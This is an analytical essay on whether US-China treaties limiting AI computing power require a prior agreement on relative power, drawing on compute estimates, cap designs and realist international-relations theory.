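# Do limits on AI computing power between states need a prior agreement on relative power?

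## Limits on AI computing power and who holds it now

Proposals to slow artificial intelligence by agreement between states usually limit computing power, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. The United States and China hold most of it, so an effective agreement would have to bind both. Under a three-year agreement, for example, neither government would let anyone on its territory train a model with more computation than any model had taken by the day of signing, and inspectors would check. Officials in Washington would ask how much of the American lead would be left at the end, since Chinese companies would have had three years to reach the same ceiling and build chip factories. Officials in Beijing would ask whether they had agreed to stay second. Either government might refuse the cap, even if it thought the cap would make the world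 safer, because of what it expected the other to be able to do afterwards.

People in both countries already reason this way. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. The Economist article *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) cites Tong Zhao, an arms-control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, on Chinese strategists' distrust of agreements with a technologically superior partner. The article links this distrust to the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century.

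Realists, who treat the distribution of power between states as the main factor in international relations, claim that rivals will not keep limits on computing power unless they first agree on a division of power. Others think states can keep a limit while the balance is unsettled, as long as each can check on the other and has time to respond to cheating. A third group would write the division into the treaty itself, for instance as a ratio of chips, instead of settling it beforehand. Bargaining theory suggests that no division may last, because the balance will keep shifting and neither side can bind itself not to exploit the shift. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead, which would make a treaty less necessary.

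### What compute is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba build their nearest competitors in China. Training a model uses an enormous amount of arithmetic to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes computation. "Compute" means the hardware and power for training and inference.

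Chips vary widely in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, with growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022.

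Peak arithmetic is a rough guide to what a chip can do. The research organisation Epoch AI has built a second index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents on long tasks. That depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) relays Epoch AI's estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while its peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. The new index is also imperfect, since one of Nvidia's newest chips delivered about half of the calculated throughput in a test on a real model. Still, two governments that wrote a cap in H100-equivalents would have to decide which kind of performance to compare.

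### Why negotiators reach for compute

AI chips are physical goods that must be manufactured and sold, whereas ideas and trained models can cross borders as files and skilled people can travel. A few companies sell most of these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts chip sales using earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage. The supply chain is also narrow. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes most of the chips in American AI data centres, and Epoch AI tracks the whole industry through three components: TSMC's most advanced wafers, the packaging that joins chips to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory.

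Large data centres are also hard to miss. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs the growth of a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia, largely from satellite pictures. The analysts saw land being cleared in October 2023. They judged the first building operational in June 2025 because its walls and roof were complete and coloured blurs in the image indicated that its cooling-tower fans were turning. They worked out the site's power supply from its cooling equipment, then its compute from the power and the likely chips. They put these at 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026.

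Huawei wasn't hiding Horinger, though; work there began with an official ceremony. Barath Harithas suggests in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China could conceal large clusters inside aluminium smelters or beside hydroelectric dams, where heavy power use looks normal, and could spread one training run over several sites. He presents this as a plausible strategy and gives no example of a concealed cluster. Still, because concealment is plausible, estimating the size of an open site successfully is only weak evidence that the same could be done for a secret one.

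### Why compute measures capability imperfectly

The same amount of computation produces more capable models each year, because researchers find better algorithms, data and training techniques, but the rate of improvement is disputed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach each of a series of capability levels falls. The median of these trends is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is 60-fold. At the lower rate, a company limited to 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a model next year that would have needed 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP this year.

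These rates describe catching up to a level that somebody has already reached, so they are most useful to the country that is behind. They are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten, and that much of the gain may come from better data or from a few techniques that help mainly at large scale. If much of it comes from those techniques, a cap on the size of training runs would slow algorithmic progress too.

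The other difficulty is that computation has shifted away from pre-training, the stage people usually think of as training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. A SemiAnalysis projection that Qian cites has pre-training falling from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to about 7% by late 2026, while post-training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from feedback, rises from about 5% to 55%. A ceiling that counted only pre-training would now miss most of the computation. Computation also adds capability after training ends, since a company with more chips can let a model reason for longer or run more copies of it.

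### The main kinds of limit

A training-run threshold limits the compute that may go into any single model, but not a country's total stock of compute. Epoch AI finds that the top frontier laboratories probably don't use the majority of the world's AI compute. A state under a threshold could keep adding chips and running more copies of the permitted models.

A stock cap limits the total computing power that a state may own or operate. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or supply a large market. Harithas estimates that China has enough chips, if it concentrates them, to match a leading American training run of about 100,000 processors, regardless of how the national totals compare. A stock cap well above that size would therefore constrain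 China's AI industry before it constrained China's best model.

A freeze holds the stock of computing power, or the size of the largest training run, at its level on a given date. A pause stops the training of new frontier models for a time. A cap on growth is looser and limits how much each side may add in a year. At the recent rate of 3.3 times a year, a stock grows 36-fold in three years, whereas under a cap of 1.5 times a year it would grow a little over threefold. Any of these measures could set the same limit for both sides or different ones, which raises the question of how power is divided between them.

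American export policy already includes limits set by ratio. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many Nvidia H200 chips as American customers do. It also reports a congressman's proposal to allow sales only while the United States has more than ten times as much compute as China.

### Who holds the compute

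The American advantage over China in AI computing power is usually put at ten to one. Published estimates range from three to one to sixteen to one, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production data to work out which country chips ended up in. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses financial disclosures and analysts' estimates to assign chips to the companies that bought them, and leaves out smuggled chips. AI Frontiers weights each country's stock of processors by their effectiveness but doesn't publish its calculation. Just Security reports a Federal Reserve analysis of high-end capacity, and Harithas counts processors without adjusting for how powerful they are. ChinaTalk reports a figure from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that compares only the top laboratories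 and includes the computing power Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Compute by country of arrival since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Compute by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five firms) | just over 5% | about 14 to 1 |
| AI Frontiers, April 2026 | National stock, weighted | not given | not given | 9 to 1 up to 12 to 1 |
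| Federal Reserve, October 2025 | High-end capacity | 74% | 14% | about 5 to 1 |
| CSIS, projection for end of 2025 | Number of chips | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | about 3 to 1 |
| IFP, via ChinaTalk | Compute of the top laboratories | not given | not given | 16 to 1 |

China's share of the world's AI computing capacity depends on the unit used to measure it. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but under 10% of the computing power, according to Epoch figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, because its chips are weaker. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures Epoch's ownership data in gigawatts of electricity and gets a Chinese share of about 11%, double the share by computing power.

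Smuggling accounts for some of the rest. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to Epoch's ownership count would raise China's share from about 5% to a little over 8%. Legal production is also uncertain, since the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their data on China as a lower bound.

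Two writers at ChinaTalk separately estimated China's total AI computing power. One added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity and reached 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other, in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimated the computing work that Chinese AI does and reached 2.8 million. The two figures support each other less than their closeness suggests, because the second assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The author's range for that share, 10% to 30%, would put the total anywhere from 1.9 million to 5.6 million.

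Together the two countries have between 80% and 90% of the world's AI compute. The Economist article gives a figure of 90% of "frontier computing power" without explaining its method, Epoch's count by country adds up to 82%, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* leaves about 10% for everyone else. The two countries have an even larger share of training compute, accounting for nearly all of the total that Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* calculates for the notable models in Epoch's database.

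The American share of each year's new compute is growing. It was 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures relayed by Banyan Hill. Future shares depend heavily on policy. IFP calculated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports from the same study that the United States would add about ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate.

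### How far apart the models are

The best American and Chinese models are much closer in capability than the two countries are in computing power. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have taken seven months on average to match a score that an American model had already reached, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The scores come from an index that uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to combine many tests into one scale, which makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common.

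Epoch dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's author would therefore add about two months to the lag, as a personal estimate. Other measures give mixed results. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September 2026 estimate that open-weight models, which anyone may download and the best of which are mostly Chinese, lag by three to six months. It suggests that the gap could widen to nine months as Washington restricts the renting of chips abroad and American companies make their models harder to copy. On Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers, the gap was only 2.7% in March 2026, according to a Stanford figure cited in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). Voters' preferences in conversation may be a poor measure of ability in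 cyber operations or research, the abilities that worry governments.

Copying may explain why a large gap in compute has produced only a small gap in model capability. IFP calculates from the past relation between compute and capability that a 16-fold compute advantage should yield a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence for the distillation estimate is thin. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a congressional committee, accepts that distillation is serious but says it can't fully explain China's progress, and he points to genuine innovations in Chinese laboratories' published papers.

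Under the three-year cap, chipmaking capacity matters as much as the current stock of chips, because it determines how fast each side can expand once the cap ends. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and only about 1% through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese-made memory. It also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. If these forecasts hold and the cap began now, the United States could still add compute far faster than China when the cap ended, unless Washington had sold China the chips in the meantime.

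## What an agreement on relative power could mean

The United States and China could accept the same estimate of how many chips each has and still disagree about their relative power, meaning what each can do to the other or against the other's will. Realists say that rivals must agree on relative power first, but "agree" could refer to at least four arrangements, and the claim is much stronger for some of them than for others.

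### Four kinds of agreement

The most demanding arrangement is a political settlement of the disputes behind the rivalry. For the United States and China, those would include the status of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips that a compute limit would cover. If realists mean a settlement, they are claiming that no limit can last until the two countries have stopped being rivals in the ways that matter most. One pair of countries that kept an important limit while still rivals in those ways would be a counterexample. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of an AI pause between two powers, cites the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited their strategic arms during the Cold War.

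A written ratio would settle much less. The two governments would fix how much compute each may have, as naval treaties once fixed tonnage, and leave Taiwan out of the agreement. China has no say in the ratios that Americans propose for chip exports, such as the congressman's floor of ten to one or the eight or nine to one that AI Frontiers suggests. For the ten-to-one floor to become an agreement, Beijing would have to accept at most a tenth of the compute the United States has, and both governments would have to agree on how much each has.

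The least demanding reading is tacit acceptance, in which neither government signs anything about power, and each stops trying to change the balance or decides that trying isn't worth it. This reading can make the realist claim circular. If the only evidence that a state has accepted the balance is that it keeps the limit, nobody could find a limit that lasted without acceptance.

A state's actions outside the limit are a better test of whether it accepts the balance of power than its compliance. CGSR's *Closing the Gap* (2024), from a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, compares an arms-control agreement to a levee on a river. Competition continues under the agreement and may intensify in areas it doesn't restrict. If China observed a freeze on chips while spending heavily on chip factories so that it could overtake the United States as soon as the freeze ended, it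 would be complying without accepting the balance.

The two governments could also leave the shares open and agree on how to change them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces rules about what the chip may compute. The chips would accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large fraction of them, had cryptographically signed the change. Such a procedure favours whichever state prefers the starting point. If the first rule froze compute at ten to one in favour of the United States and every change needed both signatures, the United States could keep its lead by refusing to sign.

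The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds no such procedure in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Plan A leaves disputes over dangerous training methods to a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout". The critic doubts that any fixed procedure would suit both powers, since two members can't break a tie and neither would want other countries to have the deciding vote. One of the plan's authors replied that governments improvising case by case, while fully informed about each other's research, would still be better than the present situation. If the critic is right, negotiators who put off the question of shares would face it again when they chose the voting rules.

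### When the two sides would have to agree

How much the realists are claiming also depends on when the agreement on power must come. If it must come before any talks on compute, the two governments need a separate negotiation, and the computing power they are dividing grows while they talk. At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, an American stock of 80 units and a Chinese stock of 8 would become 264 and about 26 within a year.

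States might instead settle their relative power and the limits on computing power in the same bargain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, while the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use this system to build far more powerful AI, and threatens war. To avoid war, the United States lets China verify that American development is moving slowly. In return for leaving the United States ahead, China might receive access to older models or a share of the economic gains.

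The two governments in this scenario accept the balance of power when they accept the inspections and the payments, not before. If that counts as prior agreement because they signed before the limit took effect, the realist claim is nearly trivial, because states must agree on the terms of any treaty before they keep it, and any treaty between rivals affects their power. A more substantial claim would be that the terms must include an explicit division, or that treaties without one tend to fail.

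States could also come to accept their relative power as a result of the limit. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says one of Plan A's principles is that companies in several countries should reach comparable capability. The deal would have to create that balance over the years after signing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise proposes to introduce its full restrictions in stages. If states can keep a limit for years while they get used to the balance it produces, realists are wrong that acceptance must come first. A realist might reply that both governments foresaw the new balance and accepted it when they signed. But then the realist's claim would be only that states must accept the balance by the time they sign.

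### Four limits applied to the same balance

Suppose the United States holds 80 units of compute, China 8 and everyone else 12, the shares that Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives for the world before Plan A begins. A treaty could then impose any of four limits.

| Limit | United States | China | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 | 72 |
| Equal cap at 20 | 20 | 8, rising to 20 | 2.5 to 1, falling to 1 to 1 | 12, falling to 0 |
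| Cut by half | 40 | 4 | 10 to 1 | 36 |
| Threshold of 1 unit per training run | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 | 72 |

China may gain from a freeze, compared with having no deal, even though the freeze appears to favor the United States, which would keep ten times as much compute. Without a freeze, if both countries' stocks grew 3.3-fold in a year, the gap between them would widen from 72 units to about 238. Chinese companies could also keep improving their algorithms under a freeze on chips. The Chinese government would welcome the freeze if it expected to fall further behind, but if it expected its chip industry to overtake America's, it would see the freeze as locking China into second place.

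Under an equal cap of 20 units, the United States gives up 60 units and China may add 12. China gains most in relative terms, but it would start with 8 units and need to make or buy the other 12. If companies only switched off the 60 American units, the United States could return to 80 much faster than China could build beyond 20. The 12 units in other countries would also matter more, since they equal 15% of the American stock before the cap and 60% after it. If American allies owned them all, Beijing might compare its 20 units with a combined American and allied total of 32.

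Parity could also make cheating harder to deter. Gan models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. These ideas help less as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. A follower with as much compute as the leader, relying on its own research, needs only 4.4 months. That gives the leader less time to respond, and Gan calculates that deterring a secret advance then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures are illustrative, since Gan chose the value each country places on winning, and the model lets compute keep growing during the pause, which a stock cap would prevent. Still, the equal cap that China might consider fairest could be harder to keep than the freeze.

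Halving both countries' computing power keeps the ratio at ten to one and reduces the gap from 72 units to 36. Beijing could point out that the United States had given up ten times as much, and Washington that its lead was intact. But equal percentage cuts can have unequal effects. If a frontier AI programme needed 5 units, the United States, with 40 units left, could run eight, while China, with 4, could run none. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a Cold War essay, raised a similar objection to proposed missile cuts that would have increased the number of Soviet warheads per American launcher from fewer than five to about six.

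For the threshold, one unit is the computation that a fixed set of chips can do in a few months. The United States would no longer be able to train larger models than China, but it could still train 80 at a time, compared with China's 8. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state with more total compute could run more AI research assistants, find better algorithms and pull ahead without breaking a limit on training.

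Who gains from a threshold also depends on its level. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Those four would ban training outright above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. A high threshold would stop only the companies with the largest training runs, most of them American, while a low one would stop Chinese companies too. Two of the four proposals would also ban data centres above a certain processing speed, but they set that limit at different levels.

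All four limits divide power, even if the treaty mentions only chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that fear of a common danger doesn't settle which government should keep the lead or how the two should share the gains. In his view, Beijing would regard a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment, and Washington would reject a deal that gave the advantage away. By this reasoning, Beijing would see the freeze as containment, and Washington would reject the equal cap.

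### Why compute is a poor unit of power

Even the 80 and the 8 depend on how one counts chips. AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia's H200 has 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip, the 910C, and 50% more memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory. So 100 H200s equal 132 910Cs by processing power but 150 by bandwidth. Companies may also build data centres outside their home countries, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, so negotiators would have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counted towards the American 80 or everyone else's 12.

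Chinese sources show that a different count can even change who is ahead. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, that gives China 39% of the world's computing capacity meant for AI ("intelligent computing" in Chinese usage) and the United States 31%. An older CAICT count, in the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2022), gave China 33% of the world's computing power of all kinds, including ordinary servers.

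Other Chinese agencies disagree with that ranking and, apparently, with each other. China's industry ministry put the country's intelligent computing at 90 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second) at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). By August 2025, the head of the National Data Administration was citing 780 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). The same agency's figure for the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). New construction could hardly explain a rise from 90 to 780 EFLOPS in eight months, so the ministry and the agency probably counted different things.

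A mistake in the count would have lasting effects. If China had 12 units and everyone believed it had 8, a ratio written as 10 to 1 would actually be 6.7 to 1. AI Frontiers warns that an error in a yearly estimate could lead Washington to approve or block a year's worth of chip orders, and the chips would remain in use for several years after the correction.

Even a perfect count of compute wouldn't measure relative power, because other sources of power change independently. If American researchers found algorithms twice as efficient as China's, 20 American units of compute would do the work of 40 Chinese ones. China has the advantage in electricity, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call the American lead in data centres fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists electricity,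 batteries, drones and industrial robots among many products in which China leads. Qian and Liu put China's share of the world's yearly robot installations at about 52%. Manufacturing capacity affects how much a country gains from AI, since a country that can build a million drones gains more from an AI system that designs a better one.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI, and expects AI to become able to alter the balance of power among nations. If both claims are right, compute will track power more closely as AI improves. Negotiators might choose compute as their unit even if both sides knew that it measured power badly, because inspectors can count chips but can't measure algorithmic skill.

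Military power raises a further problem, since a state may care less about its share of compute than about what its rival could do with a larger share. In the threatened-war scenario, China has few chips but gets bargaining power from its weapons. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises a leading state might make. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader advance but rules out uses that threaten others, such as undermining their nuclear deterrents. If China found a sovereignty guarantee convincing, it might tolerate 8 units against 80.

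Aarne and Petrie expect the leading state to prefer a sovereignty guarantee, because it could keep most of the benefits of its lead. The weaker state has reason to refuse, because it might have fallen too far behind to respond or bargain for a better deal by the time somebody invented a weapon that the guarantee didn't cover. Aarne and Petrie also think that verifying the guarantee would be extremely difficult, since inspectors might have to watch a country's whole research effort.

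### When both sides expect to come out ahead

Because compute and power differ, the two governments could accept the same cap and each expect to gain from it. Under a cap of 20 units each, American officials might expect their companies to build better models, while Chinese officials might expect their factories to make better use of the models they had. Both could be right if the United States ended up with the better software business and China with the larger robot industry. But if each expected to prevail in a military crisis, at least one would be wrong.

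The governments might also want different things from the cap. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes agreements meant to promote stability by limiting especially dangerous weapons from those meant to secure an advantage by keeping a favourable balance of power. A government that wanted stability could accept some loss of relative power in return for a lower risk of a sudden attack, while its partner could sign the same text to gain an advantage.

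Optimism on both sides about a race can even make a limit easier to keep, because a state that expects a large share of control over the future has more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from cheating. In Gan's main example, each country expects half of that control if they race, and each needs a response window of at least 6.9 months for cooperation to be worth its monitoring costs. Putting 60% for both countries into Gan's formulas lowers the minimum to about 3.2 months. Both governments can expect 60% even though they can't both get it. Putting in 40% for both raises the minimum to about 11 months.

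That result depends on Gan's assumption that each country keeps the same share under the deal as it would win in a race. A government that expects to do well only without the deal has less reason to sign. The critic of Plan A doubts that Beijing expects to fall behind, given China's strength in manufacturing. The plan's author concedes that this would weaken China's motive for a deal, but adds that it would strengthen America's, since the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. If both governments expected to win a race, neither would have that reason to sign, though fear of a catastrophe might still persuade them.

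Differing expectations can also cause trouble after states sign an agreement. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union both used the term "strategic stability" in negotiating START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons they signed in 1991, but disagreed about what it required. The final text followed the American interpretation and tipped the nuclear balance towards the United States. The Soviet Union collapsed within months, so this case gives little evidence of how a disappointed party behaves when it stays strong enough to leave the treaty.

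China would be strong enough to leave a compute treaty, and it could learn fairly soon from inspections whether its expectations had been right. Suppose that three years into an equal cap, American companies had built much better models with the same 20 units. China could ask for a larger share, build chips in secret or withdraw. An agreed procedure for changing the shares would make asking more attractive than cheating or leaving, unless the United States could veto every request.

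## The realist argument that the balance must be agreed first

Realists want rivals to agree on relative power before they limit compute because of how they expect states to behave when nobody can protect them from each other. Their argument has five steps:

1. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements or defend them.
2. Each state therefore judges a deal by its relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with what its rival gains.
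3. A limit on a source of power, such as compute, fixes the balance between rivals or changes it.
4. A state that rejects the resulting balance will refuse the limit or cheat on it.
5. Rivals must therefore agree on the balance before a limit can last.

Hans Morgenthau, Joseph Grieco and Colin Gray each made part of this argument long before anyone proposed limiting compute. Each would have asked the United States and China to agree on a different thing.

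### What Morgenthau, Grieco and Gray argued

Morgenthau's *Politics Among Nations* (1948), for decades a standard American textbook, treats weapons as a symptom of political conflict. In his chapter on disarmament, he argued that nations arm because they think they may have to fight, and that if they lost their weapons they would fight with their fists or get new weapons. By this reasoning, a treaty that limited chips without settling the status of Taiwan would not change the motives of the American and Chinese governments. They would look for an advantage in algorithms, drones or anything else the treaty didn't cover.

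Morgenthau thought arms negotiations were especially hard because negotiators had to agree on a ratio, meaning how strong each country should be compared with the others, and then on a standard of allocation, which turns the ratio into numbers of particular weapons. At the disarmament conference of the early 1930s, France and Germany could not agree on the ratio. Germany demanded equality, and France wanted to stay ahead because it feared Germany. Even if both had accepted equality, they would still have had to decide how many trained French reservists balanced Germany's larger population.

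Morgenthau concluded that rivals must settle their contest for power on terms acceptable to both before they can limit arms. If Washington and Beijing negotiated limits on computing power, they could disagree about the ratio, such as ten to one or parity, and about the standard of allocation, such as arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. A political settlement would help them more with the ratio than with the standard, because even engineers from friendly states can disagree about how to compare an Nvidia chip with a Huawei one, though their governments would have less reason to care.

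In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) made a general argument against liberal institutionalists, who accept that the lack of a world government makes cooperation harder but think that international institutions can help states cooperate anyway. They worried mainly about cheating. Grieco replied that a state may refuse a deal that everybody would keep, because its partner would gain more from it. In a passage quoted by the political scientist Lieshout, he says that states' fundamental goal is to prevent others from "achieving advances in their relative capabilities". A state with that goal will stay out of an arrangement, or leave it, even if it would make large absolute gains.

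Grieco put this in a formula, U = V − k(W − V). V is what a state gains from a deal, W is what its partner gains, and k measures how much the state minds the difference. U is what the deal is worth to the state after accounting for that difference. Suppose the United States would gain 5 from a compute cap and China would gain 15. If k is zero, the cap is worth 5 to Washington, which accepts it. If k is 0.5, the cap is worth nothing to Washington, and if k is 1, it is worth −5.

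The formula also implies that the state that gains less will accept a deal if its gain is at least k/(1 + k) of its rival's. If k is 1, it must gain at least half as much as its rival, and if k is 4, at least four-fifths as much. Both states will accept an equal division of the gains, however high k is. So a concern for relative gains narrows the bargaining range, the set of deals both sides prefer to no deal, but does not necessarily eliminate it. Grieco expected k to be higher between long-standing adversaries and in matters of security, which suggests a high value for the United States and China, although nobody has a way to measure it.

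Gray (1992) was more pessimistic, arguing in *House of cards* that the more reason nations have to fight each other, the less they will want significant limits on their arms. Borrowing a phrase from the columnist George Will, he concluded that arms control must be either impossible, as it is between the enemies who need it, or unimportant, as it is between friends. He thought arms agreements had only reflected the state of relations between countries and had never improved them.

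*On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Payne, 2020), a tribute to Gray by a former Pentagon official, cites some support for this. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said that political relations had determined the success of arms control much more than arms control had determined political relations. Payne adds that American efforts to steer Soviet nuclear forces towards what Washington considered stability mostly failed until relations improved with the collapse of the Soviet Union, and failed again once relations with Russia soured. But steering Soviet forces in this way is a demanding test of arms control, because a treaty could limit the number of Soviet missiles without changing how Soviet generals thought about nuclear war.

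Gray's paradox also covers only the extremes, close friends and countries on the verge of war, and leaves out the cases in between. Suppose that as two countries become more hostile, their need for a limit rises steadily from 0 to 10 and their willingness to keep one falls steadily from 10 to 0. If the value of arms control is the need multiplied by the willingness, it is zero at both extremes and 25 halfway between them. Even if Gray is right about how hostility affects need and willingness, limits could still be useful to rivals that are not about to fight.

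Morgenthau's settlement and the friendlier relations that Gray thought necessary would both have to come before a limit on compute. Grieco's condition is about how a deal divides its gains, and negotiators could meet it in the treaty itself.

### When a rival's gain becomes a threat

Almost everyone agrees that the world lacks a government, but it is less clear that this makes states compare their gains with those of other states. The Dutch government doesn't worry when Belgium gains more from a trade deal, although no authority stands above both. Political scientists have therefore tried to work out when a rival's gain is dangerous.

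Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) starts from the fact that a state arming for its own protection usually makes its neighbours less safe. The size of this effect depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. States can protect themselves without frightening each other if defenders have the advantage and everyone can recognise a defensive weapon. But when attackers have the advantage and all weapons look alike, even states that want only to be left alone will tend to arm against each other.

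The relative ease of attack and defence, which Jervis discusses, affects how precisely rivals have to agree on a balance. Suppose that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. Both countries are then safe at any ratio between three to one and one to three, so they don't need to agree on an exact figure. If an attacker needs only half the defender's strength, no ratio makes both safe, and at parity both are exposed. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China. If compute were all that counted, China would be safe only if attackers needed more than ten times the strength of defenders.

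Compute does badly on Jervis's other test, because chips that train a model to find and repair software flaws can also train one to exploit them. Inspectors could count the chips without learning which purpose they served. It is harder to say how AI will affect the balance between attack and defence. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, describes how drones that increasingly rely on AI have helped Ukraine stop a much larger army, along a front where a 20-mile strip is deadly to anyone who enters it. That looks like an advantage for the defender, but Ferguson attributes Ukraine's success to Russia's incompetence and inferior technology, and expects AI to favour major powers over smaller ones, all else being equal.

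Robert Powell went further in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). In his model, states care only about what they end up with, not about being ahead for its own sake. They first choose whether to cooperate, which determines how strong each becomes. Then they decide whether to attack, and the stronger state has the better chance of winning. A state worries about its rival's gain only if the rival could profitably use that gain to attack it.

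A simple example shows the condition. Two countries each hold half of something worth 100, so each has 50.

- While they are equally strong, each would have a 50% chance of taking everything in a war. A war is therefore worth 50 minus the cost of fighting, and neither attacks.
- They then make a deal that benefits both, but one country gains more and its chance of winning a war rises to 60%.
- A war is now worth 60 minus the cost of fighting to the stronger country. It will attack if fighting costs less than 10, and keep its 50 if fighting costs more.
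- The weaker country can foresee this. If fighting is cheap, it may refuse the deal even though the deal would have made it richer. If fighting is expensive, it can accept the deal and ignore the difference.

So the strength of the realist argument depends on how destructive a war would be. Between two nuclear powers, it would be extremely destructive. If winning is worth 100 but the war does 200 in damage to each country, even certain victory would leave the winner 100 worse off, and no advantage in compute would make an attack worthwhile. Under those assumptions, China could accept having a tenth of America's compute, and the United States could accept parity.

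Suppose an AI model running on a very large stock of chips could track every Chinese submarine or disable the systems that carry launch orders. China could no longer be sure of retaliating, and the United States' expected losses from a war might drop from 200 to 5. A shift of ten percentage points in the odds would then be enough to make an attack worthwhile. China could tolerate an American lead today, but not once it expected that lead to produce such a model. The United States would likewise find parity intolerable if it expected China to develop such a model.

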